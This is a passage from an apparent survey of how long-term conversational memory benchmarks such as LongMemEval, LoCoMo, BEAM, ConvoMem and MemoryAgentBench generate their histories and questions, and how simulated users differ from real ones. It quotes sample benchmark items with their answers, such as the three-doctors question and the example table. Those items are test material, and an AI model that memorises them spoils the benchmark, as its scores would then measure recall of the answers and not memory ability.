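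That default is harmless for a question such as how long the user's commute is, but it implies a user who chats very often. A history of 50 sessions in one month means one to two chats a day, and 500 sessions means about 16 a day.

Of the two standard lengths, LongMemEval-S has about 115,000 tokens per question and LongMemEval-M has about 500 sessions, or 1.5 million tokens. According to Wu and colleagues, the program allows 80 filler sessions for LongMemEval-S but caps the history at 115,000 tokens. The histories reach the cap first, so they have only 38 to 62 sessions. EvalScope, a toolkit for testing models, lists prompts of 480,743 to 540,467 characters for this version, so the longest is only about 12% longer than the shortest. LongMemEval-M has no cap, so the number of sessions sets the length.

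A third file, used for the evidence-only run, contains only the evidence sessions. All three files contain the same 500 questions, so they differ almost entirely in their filler.

### Five abilities and seven types of question

Wu and colleagues divide memory into five abilities. Information extraction means recalling a particular detail, whether the user or the assistant mentioned it. Multi-session reasoning combines details from several chats. Handling knowledge updates means noticing that something about the user has changed and using the current information. Temporal reasoning uses the dates of sessions and any times the user mentions. Abstention means recognising that the history doesn't contain the answer.

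Information extraction has three types of question and each of the other abilities has one, which makes seven. Their published examples, slightly shortened, are these:

| Type | Share of questions | What the history contains | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-session-user | 14% | The user listens to audiobooks on the way to work, 45 minutes each way | How long is my commute? | 45 minutes each way |
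| Single-session-assistant | 11% | The assistant recommends Roscioli for a romantic dinner in Rome | Which restaurant did you recommend? | Roscioli |
| Single-session-preference | 6% | The user asks about a flash, a lens and a bag for a Sony camera | Which accessories would suit my photography? | Any reply that suggests Sony-compatible ones |
| Multi-session | 27% | The user mentions a Korg piano, two guitars and a drum set | How many instruments do I own? | 4 |
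| Knowledge-update | 16% | The user mentions a family trip to Hawaii, and later one to Paris | Where was my most recent family trip? | Paris |
| Temporal-reasoning | 27% | The user tours a museum with a friend in January, and mentions two other museums in March and April | How many months ago did I last visit a museum with a friend? (asked in June) | 5 |
| Abstention | 30 questions | The user mentions a 10-gallon and a 20-gallon fish tank | How many fish are in my 30-gallon tank? | The user never mentioned such a tank |

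The abstention questions have no share of their own, because Wu and colleagues made them by altering questions of the other types. In one, the user asks how often they see Dr. Johnson. The history mentions only a Dr. Smith, a therapist whom the user sees every two weeks, and the reference answer points this out. A system that fetches the closest match would find Dr. Smith and could easily answer "every two weeks". *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a successor by the same lead author, tests agents that operate websites and keeps the idea by including "premise awareness" among its five abilities.

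Several of these examples depend on a small judgement. In the instruments example, the user is thinking of selling the drum set but hasn't sold it, so it still counts. In the museum example, the most recent museum visit is the wrong one because the user didn't go with a friend. In the January session, the user says only that the tour took place "today", so a system that discarded the session's date when it made its notes could not work out the five months.

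Wu and colleagues compared LongMemEval with six earlier collections of long conversations and found that none of them tested knowledge updates or recall of what the assistant had said. Some of the earlier collections consist of conversations between people, so they contain no assistant statements to recall. Assistants can forget what they said because a feature that stores facts about the user has no obvious place for a restaurant recommendation. When Wu and colleagues tested ChatGPT and Coze in August 2024, they had to leave out the single-session-assistant questions because neither product's memory kept anything the assistant had said.

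### One question from start to finish

The right answer to the multi-session question "How many different doctors did I visit?" is three: a primary care physician, an ear, nose and throat (ENT) specialist and a dermatologist. The question's identifier begins with "gpt4", which suggests GPT-4o proposed the first version.

Three sessions hold the evidence. Judging by the notes that Hindsight took on them, they run roughly as follows:

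| Date | What the user wants | Doctors mentioned along the way |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May 2023 | Advice on using a nasal spray and preparing for a colonoscopy | Dr. Lee, a dermatologist, has found a mole to be benign, and Dr. Patel prescribed the spray |
| 21 May 2023 | Help with chronic sinusitis and an explanation for feeling exhausted | Dr. Smith, the primary care physician, prescribed antibiotics for an infection, and an ENT specialist diagnosed the sinusitis |
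| 22 May 2023 | Help with sinusitis, fatigue and joint pain | The user intends to follow up with Dr. Patel |

None of these sessions is about how many doctors the user has seen. To answer "three", a system has to recognise that the Dr. Patel named on two days is one person, and that the unnamed ENT specialist is also Dr. Patel. It also has to leave out the colonoscopy, which the user has been putting off and has only begun to plan.

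Dr. Patel appears in two sessions, which is a little surprising given the rule that no session should leak another's evidence. The annotators either allowed the repetition or intended it. The leak makes this question harder because a model could count the same doctor twice.

The annotators gave this item no distant dates. The evidence falls on three consecutive days and the question on 30 May, which is consistent with the program using its May 2023 default. Chanhnourack counts 45 sessions, 479 messages and about 78,000 words in the complete history. Forty-two of the sessions have nothing to do with the answer. According to Hindsight's notes, their subjects include salsa lessons, a day trip to Joshua Tree National Park, a model spaceship, a solo holiday in Costa Rica, a vintage Cartier watch and the insurance value of a rare nickel. In one session, the user wants help correcting the grammar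 of an enquiry about an appointment system for a clinic, with questions about doctors' rosters and the price of text messages.

Random filler can act as a distractor by accident. The clinic session is about doctors throughout, and its wording is closer to the question than that of a chat about nasal spray. In that session, the user also runs a clinic's bookings on 22 May, the same day they ask about sinusitis and joint pain as a patient. One of Hindsight's notes, on the diagnosis of the infection, is dated 30 April, and the other dated notes fall between 20 and 30 May. If all 45 sessions took place in those eleven days, the user opened about four chats a day, on mostly unrelated subjects.

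Almost none of this text is needed to answer the question. In the copy that Hong and colleagues used in *Context Rot*, hosted on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face, the prompt with the full history has 111,685 tokens. A version with just the relevant passages has 506, less than half a percent as many.

Chanhnourack traced this item through his own memory system. It searched the 45 sessions by matching words and by comparing vectors, but neither search found any of the three evidence sessions. A simpler system that read the ten sessions closest in meaning to the question answered that the history recorded no doctor visits. A third, wider search by Chanhnourack's system found them, and the system placed them 13th, 15th and 16th among the 16 sessions it passed to the reader, which then counted correctly.

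Chanhnourack notes that the case is unusual. Across all the questions, only ten evidence sessions reached the reader through the wider search alone, and three of them belong to this question. It still shows how the way the evidence is written makes a question difficult. The question contains the words "doctors" and "visit", but the evidence comes from a user who wanted help with tiredness and a blocked nose, and such a request need not contain either word.

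### What the design adds to a single needle

Kamradt's test has one planted sentence, so a system passes once it has found that sentence. In LongMemEval, a question can draw on as many as six sessions, so finding some of the evidence is often not enough. Counting questions are therefore also a strict test of search. A system that finds only two of three doctors will confidently answer "two", because nothing in the text it has read shows that one is missing.

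Half of the filler in LongMemEval comes from the same kind of self-chat as the evidence. This makes the evidence harder to pick out than a sentence about a sandwich placed among startup essays, as in a needle-in-a-haystack test. A system can't find it by looking for the one session in which the user talks about personal matters, because the user does so in dozens of other sessions too.

Dates and order matter in a chat history in a way they don't in a collection of essays. Shuffling Graham's essays would not change the answer about San Francisco, but in the bereavement item the order of the two remarks decides whether the answer is three or five. The builder can therefore test whether a system replaces an old fact with a new one.

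As in a needle test, the question and its evidence stay the same whether the history has two sessions, 50 or 500, and only the amount of filler changes. Evidence sessions make up about 4% of a typical LongMemEval-S history and about 0.4% of a LongMemEval-M history.

The answer key is also more detailed than a needle test's. For every question, the released file lists the sessions that hold the evidence and marks the messages that contain it. If a memory system exposes what it fetched, a researcher can check whether it fetched the right material before looking at its answer.

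Some of these labels include more evidence than the question requires. For knowledge updates, they list both the session with the outdated fact and the one with the current fact. A system that fetches only the October remark about the bereavement group will correctly answer "five", but its search counts as incomplete. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the search had missed some of the labelled evidence in about 10% of the cases where the reader answered correctly, and most of these were knowledge updates.

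### What the builder still has to decide

Much of the procedure depends on judgement, including the choice of topics. Since 99 of the 164 attributes concern lifestyle, the facts LongMemEval tests are mostly about hobbies, shopping, travel and daily routine. Only a few attributes concern work, among them occupation, job promotions and starting a business. The list barely covers what someone who uses an assistant mainly to run a project would want it to remember, such as decisions, deadlines and the reasons for them. A builder with such users in mind could run the same procedure on a different list.

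The 25/25/50 mixture of filler is also a choice, and no principle dictates it. When Wu and colleagues tested ChatGPT and Coze, they used half ShareGPT and half simulated filler. Those histories had only three to six sessions because annotators had to type each conversation into the products by hand. The choice of filler alone can change a score, so two builders could surround the same 500 questions with different filler of the same length and report different results.

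Anyone can use the program to build a history by setting the number of sessions and the maximum length, or by supplying new questions and evidence in the same format. This lets a company test its product on histories of a certain size, but its scores are comparable with published ones only if the settings are the same.

Wu and colleagues also gave every question its own history, whereas LoCoMo asks many questions about each long history. With separate histories, an error in one affects only one question, and the builder can check the filler for conflicts with a single topic. The builder can also assemble each history from unrelated pieces, because no second question depends on the user being the same person throughout. The 42 irrelevant sessions in the doctors item don't need to describe one person's life, as long as they include no other doctors' appointments.

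The overall score is an average over all questions, so it also depends on the mix of question types. Multi-session and temporal questions make up more than half of the benchmark, and preference questions only 6%. A system that is good at date arithmetic but poor at tailoring its suggestions will score higher on LongMemEval than on a test with equal numbers of each type. Wu and colleagues don't report a survey of how often users ask each kind of question. The counts depend partly on how many proposed questions the annotators kept, and preference questions, which have a rubric instead of a short answer, are the smallest group, with about 30.

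## What other ways are there to produce a long conversation?

LongMemEval starts with a question, whereas LoCoMo and BEAM invent a person's life first and derive the questions from it. ConvoMem also starts with the question but generates its filler the same way as its evidence. MemoryAgentBench mostly uses existing long texts, which it feeds to the system in pieces.

### Two invented people and a year of events

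LoCoMo's histories are conversations between two people, with no assistant. Maharana, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*, built them as follows:

1. Give each speaker a persona. The researchers took four or five sentences about a character from Multi-Session Chat, the 2021 dataset, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo expand them with details such as age, daily habits, goals and relationships.
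2. Write a timeline for each speaker. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, produced up to 25 dated events over six to twelve months and recorded which events led to which others. It wrote three events at a time, with the earlier ones in its prompt, so that later events could follow from them.
3. Have GPT-3.5 Turbo play both speakers, session by session.
4. Let the speakers share images. The model writes a caption for the picture it wants to send and turns the caption into keywords, and the software searches the web for a match. An image-captioning model then describes the picture so that the other speaker can react to it.
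5. Have human annotators correct the result.

In the paper's example, a character called Nate gets a dog, which leads to a playdate with a neighbour's dog. His friend Joanna has pet allergies, and her replies have to stay consistent with them.

The timelines enter the conversation through the prompt. If $G$ is a speaker's set of events, $t_e$ the date of event $e$, and $t_k$ the date of session $k$, then the prompt for session $k+1$ includes the events

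$$\{e \in G \mid t_k < t_e < t_{k+1}\}.$$

If two LoCoMo sessions are dated 3 May and 17 May, the speakers can talk about events that their timelines place between those dates. The prompt also contains the persona, a summary of the story so far and a few retrieved notes on earlier messages. LoCoMo therefore uses a memory system to write a memory test, and any detail that system drops can lead to a contradiction several sessions later.

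The annotators' main job was to remove such contradictions. They also checked the conversations against the timelines and took out irrelevant images. They edited nearly 15% of the messages and removed or replaced about 19% of the images. The first version had 50 conversations averaging 304.9 messages, so they edited roughly 2,300 of about 15,000 messages.

The questions are written after the conversations, and their answers reuse the speakers' own words where possible. There are five types: questions that need one session, questions that need several, questions that depend on dates, questions that combine what a speaker said with general knowledge, and adversarial questions. Adversarial questions have no answer in the conversation and are meant to trick the system into giving one. Each answer is labeled with the messages that support it.

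Because the timeline exists before the conversation, it also serves as an answer key for a different task. The model summarises what happened to a speaker during some period, and the scorer compares the summary with the events on the timeline. LongMemEval has no equivalent task because its user has no timeline.

### Why sources disagree about LoCoMo's length

The 50 conversations in the 2024 paper average 9,209 tokens. The researchers later released only ten for others to test on. The first author, posting on GitHub as adymaharana, explained that these are the longest of the original 50. Three later papers have measured these ten, and their figures also differ from one another: *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (2025), *Where to Look and What to Use* (2026) and *DYCP* (2026).

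| Source of the count | Conversations | Sessions (average) | Turns (average) | Tokens (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maharana and colleagues | 50 | 19.3 | 304.9 | 9,209 |
| *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* | 10 | 27.2 | 588.2 | 17,390 |
| *Where to Look and What to Use* | 10 | 27.2 | not given | 20,079 |
| *DYCP* | 10 | not given | 301.0 | 25,750 |

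The 301.0 turns in the last row probably come from counting a message and its reply as one turn, though the number looks like the 2024 figure. Half of 588.2 is 294.1, and the average rises to almost exactly 301 if about half of the 27 sessions end on an unanswered message that counts as its own turn.

The token counts are harder to reconcile, and none of the three papers explains how it counted. Models split text into tokens differently, and a count also depends on whether it includes speakers' names, dates and image captions. Names, dates and captions could plausibly account for the gap between the highest and lowest counts, which is about 14 tokens per message. Lin and colleagues' figure of 32,040 tokens for reading a full LoCoMo history is higher still, and may include the question and instructions. Token counts for LongMemEval also differ. *Where to Look and What to Use* puts its two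 versions at 103,137 and 1,019,117 tokens, while Wu and colleagues give about 115,000 and 1.5 million.

Old figures also remain in use. The project's web page, Snap Research's *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*, still gives a length of 9,000 tokens. Pakhomov and colleagues list ten conversations of about 9,000 tokens, which combines the number in the release with the length in the paper. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) describes 50 conversations with roughly 200 questions each, but that average fits only the ten released conversations, which have 198.6 each. The original 50 had 7,512 questions in total, or about 150 each.

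This matters most for claims about token savings. A memory system that gives the reader 2,000 tokens per question saves 78% when measured against 9,209 tokens and 92% when measured against 25,750.

LoCoMo scores are based on different numbers of questions, too. The release has about 1,986. *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* counts 1,540 in four types, none of them adversarial, so the other 446 are presumably adversarial. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* leaves out the adversarial questions because most of the systems it compares don't support them. *DYCP* draws 50 questions at random from each conversation to save money, 500 in total.

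### One story of up to ten million tokens

Both LoCoMo figures are small beside a modern context window. Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond a Million Tokens*, wanted conversations too long for most models to read at once, but they object to reaching that length by joining short sessions from different users. The topic then changes abruptly at each join, so a system can easily tell the pieces apart and has less need to reason across them. Their benchmark, BEAM, has 100 conversations of about 100,000, 500,000, one million or ten million tokens. Each follows one user talking to an assistant:

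1. Choose a subject. People name the domains, GPT-4.1 proposes titles, themes and subtopics, and people revise these for variety.
2. Invent the user. The profile covers age, profession and personality, a network of relatives and friends with plausible ages, and a timeline. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, adds 15 to 20 narratives, which are threads such as a career or a goal that develop over the conversation.
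3. Write a plan. A model divides the story into $N$ stages with $M$ dated points each. GPT-4.1 then adds three points to each stage to make sure that the user contradicts something, updates something and gives an instruction to follow later.
4. Write the user's side. Llama splits each stage's points into $K$ batches and writes $I$ questions for each batch.
5. Write the assistant's side. One model answers each question. Another plays the user whenever the assistant asks something back or an answer seems to need a follow-up, with at most two such exchanges of each kind.

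The user therefore asks $N \times K \times I$ planned questions, for example 200 with 10 stages, 5 batches and 4 questions per batch. The researchers set $K$ and $I$ by hand for each domain and target length, because a conversation about code reaches a given length in fewer turns than one about broader subjects.

One plan is enough for a million tokens. For ten million, the researchers use ten linked plans. In one variant, each plan starts where the previous one stopped, as when a user goes from a trip to a job search. In the other, a model divides a single story among the ten plans. For a long trip abroad, the first three might cover preparation, the next five the journey and the last two the user's reflections. When a model writes a plan, its prompt contains summaries of the earlier plans and the starting points of the later ones, so that, for example, the user can book tickets before travelling.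 Parents and other close relations stay the same throughout, while new acquaintances appear gradually.

GPT-4.1-mini writes the test questions last. It picks points from the plan, such as a fact and its later revision for a question about updates. An index links each point to the messages written from it, and the model uses those messages to write a question and a reference answer and to cite its sources. A human evaluator discards invalid candidates and corrects small inconsistencies. Each conversation has 20 questions, two for each of ten abilities, so BEAM has 2,000 in total. The abilities include putting events in order and summarising, which make sense only if the sessions belong to one story.

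Human raters scored the conversations at 4.53 out of 5 for coherence, 4.57 for realism and 4.64 for depth. These ratings are hard to interpret for the longest conversations, which the raters almost certainly did not read in full. A conversation of ten million tokens is about 7.5 million words, which would take 500 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

No model read them in full either. The model playing the assistant works from the plan, recent messages and summaries of earlier ones. BEAM's conversations are therefore most consistent on what the plan covers, and a minor detail that the summaries omit could change by accident.

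### Evidence and filler from one process

ConvoMem generates its evidence and filler sessions in the same way, without trying to link them into one long story. For each step, it picks a model at random from several families, mainly Gemini and GPT-4. Pakhomov and colleagues were concerned that in LongMemEval, where some of the filler comes from other collections, a system might recognise evidence sessions by their style.

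The pipeline starts with people who have office jobs, such as financial analysts, sales executives and IT administrators. For each person, a model writes 50 to 100 scenarios in a single request, which lets it avoid repeating itself. Each scenario includes a question the person might ask. A model then turns each scenario, one at a time, into a question, an answer and the one to six messages that contain the evidence. In one example, a user buys 50 shares, later buys 30 more and then sells 20. A system needs all three messages to work out that the user owns 60 shares.

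In the last phase, a model writes a conversation of 80 to 120 messages around each evidence message. The evidence message must appear word for word, so a program can check by matching text that it is there exactly once. This avoids the reading that LongMemEval's annotators had to do. But because the evidence message is written to contain the answer, the facts tend to be explicit, which makes them easier to catch than LongMemEval's passing mentions. In one example, a user tells the assistant outright that the client meeting has to move to Friday.

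Models also check the finished questions, and the pipeline has no human step. Each checking model must answer correctly at least twice in a row when given only the evidence conversations, and must fail without them. When the evidence is spread over several conversations, the software removes them one at a time and rejects the question if a model still answers correctly with one missing.

Requiring repeated answers filters out questions that a model gets right by luck. If each of $m$ models has a chance $p$ of answering correctly on any one try, and the tries are independent, a question passes with probability

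$$p^{2m}.$$

With two models, a question they answer correctly half the time passes in about 6% of cases, and one they answer correctly 90% of the time passes in about 66%. The filter is much weaker against mistakes the models share. If the generating model writes a wrong reference answer and the checking models misread the evidence in the same way, the question will still pass.

Pakhomov and colleagues use small models such as GPT-4o-mini for these checks. If even a weak model can answer from the evidence, a failure on the full history suggests a problem with memory rather than reasoning. However, the checks also remove any question that is too hard for a weak model to reason through.

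Fewer than 5% of the generated examples pass every check, so producing the 75,336 finished questions took more than 1.5 million candidates. Regenerating the whole dataset takes about 24 hours. The dataset is large enough to compare systems on particular kinds of question, but the questions are unevenly distributed. Only 97 of the 5,079 preference questions need more than one evidence message, and only 16 of the 12,745 questions about the assistant's own statements need six. Pakhomov and colleagues report that roughly 40% of all questions need a single evidence message, but their own breakdown has 36,860 such questions, or 49%.

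In ConvoMem, the tester can surround a question with 2 to 300 conversations. These share a style, but no plan or timeline connects them into a story.

### Reusing texts that already exist

Building a history out of published texts takes less work than writing one. Hu, Wang and McAuley (2026), in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, point out that many long-text tests already exist, but that they present the whole text at once. A memory system receives its material bit by bit, so their benchmark, MemoryAgentBench, converts existing tests to present the text that way.

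The software cuts a text into chunks of 512 or 4,096 tokens and wraps each one in a user message with a date. The message explains what the chunk is, for example part of a novel the user has been reading, and asks the assistant to memorise it for later questions. A scripted reply confirms that it has. Once the system has received every chunk in order, the questions begin. The material is very mixed (K is 1,024 tokens and M about a million):

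| Material | Average length | Histories | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference passages, in two sets | 197K and 421K | 2 | 200 |
| LongMemEval chats, merged | 355K | 5 | 300 |
| Novels, with questions on what happens next | 534K | 5 | 500 |
| Labelled sentences, to classify new ones | 103K | 5 | 500 |
| Dialogues about films, to recommend others | 1.44M | 1 | 200 |
| Novels to summarise | 172K | 100 | 100 |
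| Detective novels | 124K | 10 | 71 |
| Numbered facts, some contradicted later | 262K | 2 | 200 |

Hu and colleagues made two of these parts themselves. For the questions on what happens next, software finds the ten most frequently mentioned characters in a novel, and GPT-4o extracts 101 events from their stories. The system is given up to five events and has to pick the next one from six options, five of which GPT-4o invented. The procedure needs no human annotation, so it works on any other long novel.

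The numbered facts come from an existing collection that pairs each true statement with an altered one. The altered version appears later with a higher number, and the prompt includes the rule that higher numbers are newer. This makes the updates artificially clear. When a user mentions a new address in an ordinary conversation, the system has to work out without any numbering that it replaces the old one.

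Most of these histories have many questions each, because a memory system spends most of its time building its memory, before the first question arrives. For this reason, Hu and colleagues merged LongMemEval's separate histories into five, with 60 questions on each. They timed a system called Mem0 on the merged chats in 512-token chunks. It took 18,483 seconds, a little over five hours, to build its memory, and 1.6 seconds to answer a question. But merging means that a stray fact in the filler can conflict with the answer to any of the 60 questions.

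The request to memorise also makes the test easier in one respect. Every chunk arrives with an instruction to store it, so the system still has to compress the text but doesn't have to notice which remarks are worth keeping, as an assistant must in ordinary use. Much of the material also isn't about a user, so a system can do well on a detective novel without storing any facts about the person it is talking to.

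### The designs side by side

| | LongMemEval | LoCoMo | BEAM | ConvoMem | MemoryAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What comes first | The question | The life story | The life story, with points added for the test | The question | An existing text, for most tasks |
| Questions per history | 1 | About 199 | 20 | 1 | 1 to 200 |
| Can a tester set the length? | Yes, by adding filler | No | Only by choosing one of four lengths | Yes, from 2 to 300 conversations | For much of the material |
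| Coherence across sessions | Evidence sessions only | Two linked lives over some months | One plan, or ten linked plans | Shared style, no shared story | Strong in novels, weak elsewhere |
| Main cost | About 400 hours of manual work | Correcting whole conversations by hand | Generating every message, then choosing questions by hand | About 24 hours of automatic generation | Adapting existing data |
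| Human checking | Every question and evidence session | Messages, images and agreement with the timelines | Topics and questions, with ratings of the conversations | None in the pipeline | Mostly whatever the source datasets had |

The table also shows why so many questions in LoCoMo and BEAM share a history. Producing a long connected conversation takes a lot of work, but adding another question about it takes little. LongMemEval histories are easy to assemble, so every question can have its own.

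### Connected stories are hard to lengthen

LongMemEval lengthens a history by drawing another chat from a pool, and the new chat only has to avoid conflicting with one question. LongMemEval-M contains about 750 million tokens of history (500 histories of 1.5 million each), but most of that is filler that it can reuse across histories.

A connected story offers no such shortcut, because each new session has to agree with every earlier one. Checking $n$ sessions for contradictions means comparing

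$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs. For a LoCoMo conversation of 27 sessions that is 351 pairs, which annotators can manage by reading the conversation through with care. For 500 sessions it is 124,750. The new session must also leave the existing answers intact. If Nate takes his dog to the vet once more, any question about how many times he has been there needs a new answer, and someone has to look for such cases among about 199 questions. Maharana and colleagues didn't extend any conversations to get a longer release. They kept the ten longest and dropped the other 40.

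Tavakoli and colleagues generated all the text of their long conversations from scratch. The steps between their published abstention scores imply 20 conversations at 100,000 tokens, 35 at 500,000, 35 at one million and 10 at ten million, or about 155 million tokens in total. The ten longest conversations account for nearly two thirds of the text but only 200 of the 2,000 questions. Longer conversations are also harder to check, because the human evaluator can compare a question with the messages it cites but would be unlikely to come across a conflicting remark five million tokens away.

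A connected story costs more to produce than a shuffled history, but its filler is harder to set aside. A dog may come up repeatedly in a connected story, with only one mention that answers the question, while a shuffled history may have only one session about dogs. Hong and colleagues found that models did better when the haystack's sentences were in random order, which also suggests that connected text is harder to search, though they shuffled essays, not chat sessions.

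Repetition can also help a system. Friends who talk for months return to the same subjects, so a memory system that fails to store a fact in March may get another chance to store it in June. LongMemEval's annotators tried to prevent this by keeping each piece of evidence out of the other sessions. In a connected story, a benchmark builder can do this only by making the speakers unnaturally avoid repeating facts about their lives.

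The effect of length is also easier to study with independent sessions, because LongMemEval's questions stay the same when the filler grows. BEAM's longer conversations are different stories with different questions, so when a model's average score falls between one million and ten million tokens, harder questions may explain some of the drop. The full-context baseline can't show whether they do, because none of the four models Tavakoli and colleagues tested could read ten million tokens. Each model received only the most recent part of the conversation that fit its window, so it had no access to anything the user had said before that.

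## How closely do simulated conversations resemble real ones?

Language models playing users write longer, politer and more complete messages than people do, and they complain less. Researchers have measured this mostly in chats about tasks such as changing a flight. The memory benchmarks rely on the same technique, self-chat, but applying the findings to them is partly inference. The differences probably make a memory test easier than real use in some ways and harder in others.

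### Model-played users against people

The largest comparison uses τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer-service requests for an airline and a shop. A language model normally plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 of the benchmark's tasks and ran the same tasks with 31 models in that role. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

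When simulating users, GPT-4o wrote short messages in 1.0% of its turns, compared with 29.0% for real people. It was polite in 49.0% of turns, compared with 15.3% for people. It also expressed uncertainty twice as often (14.6% compared with 7.3%), even when its instructions were unambiguous. A simulated customer often opens with a full name, an email address, an order number and a date, while a person might only ask for help with a return "under Sarah". When something goes wrong, people are more likely to accuse the agent, while GPT-4o calmly tries another approach.

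Zhou and colleagues turned such differences into scores. If a feature appears at rate $M$ in a model's messages and $H$ in people's, the similarity is

$$\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times 100.$$

GPT-4o scores about 7 for short turns and 48 for politeness. The overall index averages four groups of behavioural scores with two other scores, one for how often the agent succeeds and one for how users rate it. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 against one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

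The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people. The human customers were also playing a part and had no real money at stake, so real customers may differ even more from the models.

Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, started from real logs instead of using people to role-play. They selected about 1,000 task-focused conversations in 16 subject areas from WildChat and LMSYS-1M, two public collections of chatbot conversations, and summarised what each user was trying to do. Simulated users then pursued the same goals with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. Their framework, realsim, compares the real and simulated conversations on eight dimensions: intent, feedback, emotion, personal information, knowledge, length, language and errors.

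Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while the six simulators that relied on prompting wrote between 309 and 2,102. A grammar checker found an error rate of 9.17 for real users and 2 to 3 for GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3. GPT-5.2 was closer to real users, at 6.5 to 9.9.

Simulated users also revealed more than real users about their relationships, past and plans, which matters more for memory than spelling does. A persona written to fit the task widened this gap. GPT-4o-mini's distance from real users rose from 49.6 with a generic persona to 77.7 with a fitted one, and GPT-5.2's rose from 58.0 to 91.5, where 0 means identical patterns of disclosure. LongMemEval, LoCoMo and BEAM all give the model a background or persona, so their simulated users probably disclose personal facts more readily than real users.

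Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, collected 2,124 chats from 146 people and 1,856 from simulated users. Both groups planned trips, meals, gifts or how to learn a new skill.

| | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per user message | 37 | 178 |
| Polite in tone | 4.7% | 99.8% |
| Only positive feedback to the assistant | 25.1% | 99.6% |
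| Promise to follow the advice | 13.6% | 95.6% |
| Dependence on earlier messages, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.12 |

People talked to models from several companies, while simulated users talked only to OpenAI's. This difference might explain some of the gap in feedback, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Wang and colleagues' politeness figures also differ from Zhou and colleagues' because Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o judge tone, while Zhou and colleagues counted polite turns with word lists.

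A stronger model doesn't reliably simulate users more realistically. GPT-4o-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-4o on Zhou and colleagues' index (72.1 against 71.2). Better instructions may not be enough either. When the same researchers rewrote GPT-5 mini's prompt to reflect their findings and tested it on 50 tasks, some of its habits became more like people's, but its index score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

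Training on real messages has given mixed results. UserLM, a small model trained on WildChat, came closest to real users on five of the seven distance measures in Liu and colleagues' comparison. But some of the real conversations in the comparison also came from WildChat, and the software rejected any UserLM message shorter than 3 words or longer than 25. On τ-bench, UserLM scored only 62.0 and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. *DIAL* (2025) reports better results from adversarial training, in which a classifier is trained to distinguish simulated users from real ones and the simulator is trained to produce messages that the classifier labels as real. Human judges also found the simulated users harder to tell apart from people, and the problems that arose in simulated chats matched those in real ones more closely.

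### Real conversations over weeks and months

*REALTALK*, which three of LoCoMo's researchers later worked on, allows a direct comparison between simulated and real conversations. Ten Americans aged 18 to 25 each chatted with two partners, producing ten conversations of 16 to 21 days. The chats weren't entirely spontaneous, because the instructions required at least 50 messages a day and encouraged references to times and places, which are convenient for memory questions.

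Even so, the real messages look quite different from LoCoMo's. People made typos and wrote "dunno" and "imo". The median wait for a reply was 2.2 minutes and the average was 21 minutes, and one wait lasted 27.9 hours. People also sent several messages in a row, 2.31 on average and 68 at most. When the researchers scored both sets with GPT-4o-mini and smaller classifiers, LoCoMo's speakers showed a narrower range of emotion and far more empathy, and they resembled one another more.

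Benchmark builders sometimes tell the model to leave out these habits. *DyadMem* (2026), a later memory benchmark, prompts the model for an "utterly real" chat log but forbids two consecutive messages from the same speaker, so if the user has several things to say, the model must put them into one message.

REALTALK also has 728 memory questions written by human annotators. Given the full conversation, GPT-4o answered 52% of the questions that combine several sessions and 74% of those about dates. Given only human-written lists of each session's key events, it answered 27% and 50%. A memory system that keeps only the main events of real chats would therefore lose much of the information needed to answer these questions. These scores don't show whether real chats are harder than LoCoMo's, because the questions differ too.

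Few dialogue-memory datasets are written entirely by people. *LMEB* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for search models, lists the origins of six, and REALTALK is the only one where people wrote both the conversations and the questions. *LMEB* labels LongMemEval's conversations as AI-written, but this is a simplification because its ShareGPT filler includes messages from real users.

REALTALK's conversations are between friends, and people may talk differently to an assistant. Behnam and colleagues' companion chats are closer to talking to an assistant. Few of the sampled messages needed anything from outside the current thread. For those that did, the furthest message required was a median of 2,157 messages back, and the nearest was a median of 450 back. Two of the ten people account for 73% of the messages, so these distances mostly describe very heavy users.

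In *MemUse*, Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara (2026) had 40 people use a diary companion built on GPT-4.1-mini for four months. Across 1,872 sessions, they found 147 explicit references to earlier sessions, or 1.4% of user turns. Their method misses references without a phrase such as "do you remember", so the true rate is higher. By their count, MemoryBank, LoCoMo and REALTALK have one test question for every four to seven user turns. LongMemEval, with a single question per history, has one for about 245 turns.

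In 62 of the 147 cases, the user repeated something the companion should already have known, using phrases such as "as I mentioned before". Real users therefore sometimes repeat a fact, often in the conversation where it is needed.

### What the differences do to a memory test

The three task studies didn't measure memory, so their relevance to memory scores is an inference from how the conversations look. That inference is weakest for length and politeness in LongMemEval, because Wu and colleagues' instructions kept user messages short and neutral, and annotators edited most of the evidence sessions. The findings apply more directly to benchmarks without such precautions.

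Clear statements make a test easier. In LongMemEval, an annotator confirms that each evidence session contains the fact, so the information is always there in usable form. A real user might spread the news of Ana's move from Porto to Valencia over three messages: "guess who's leaving porto", "Ana lol", "valencia!!" A memory system that stores each message separately would record the city without the person moving there. Wang and colleagues found that people's messages depend more on what came before, which suggests that this problem is common, though they studied single conversations, not stored memories.

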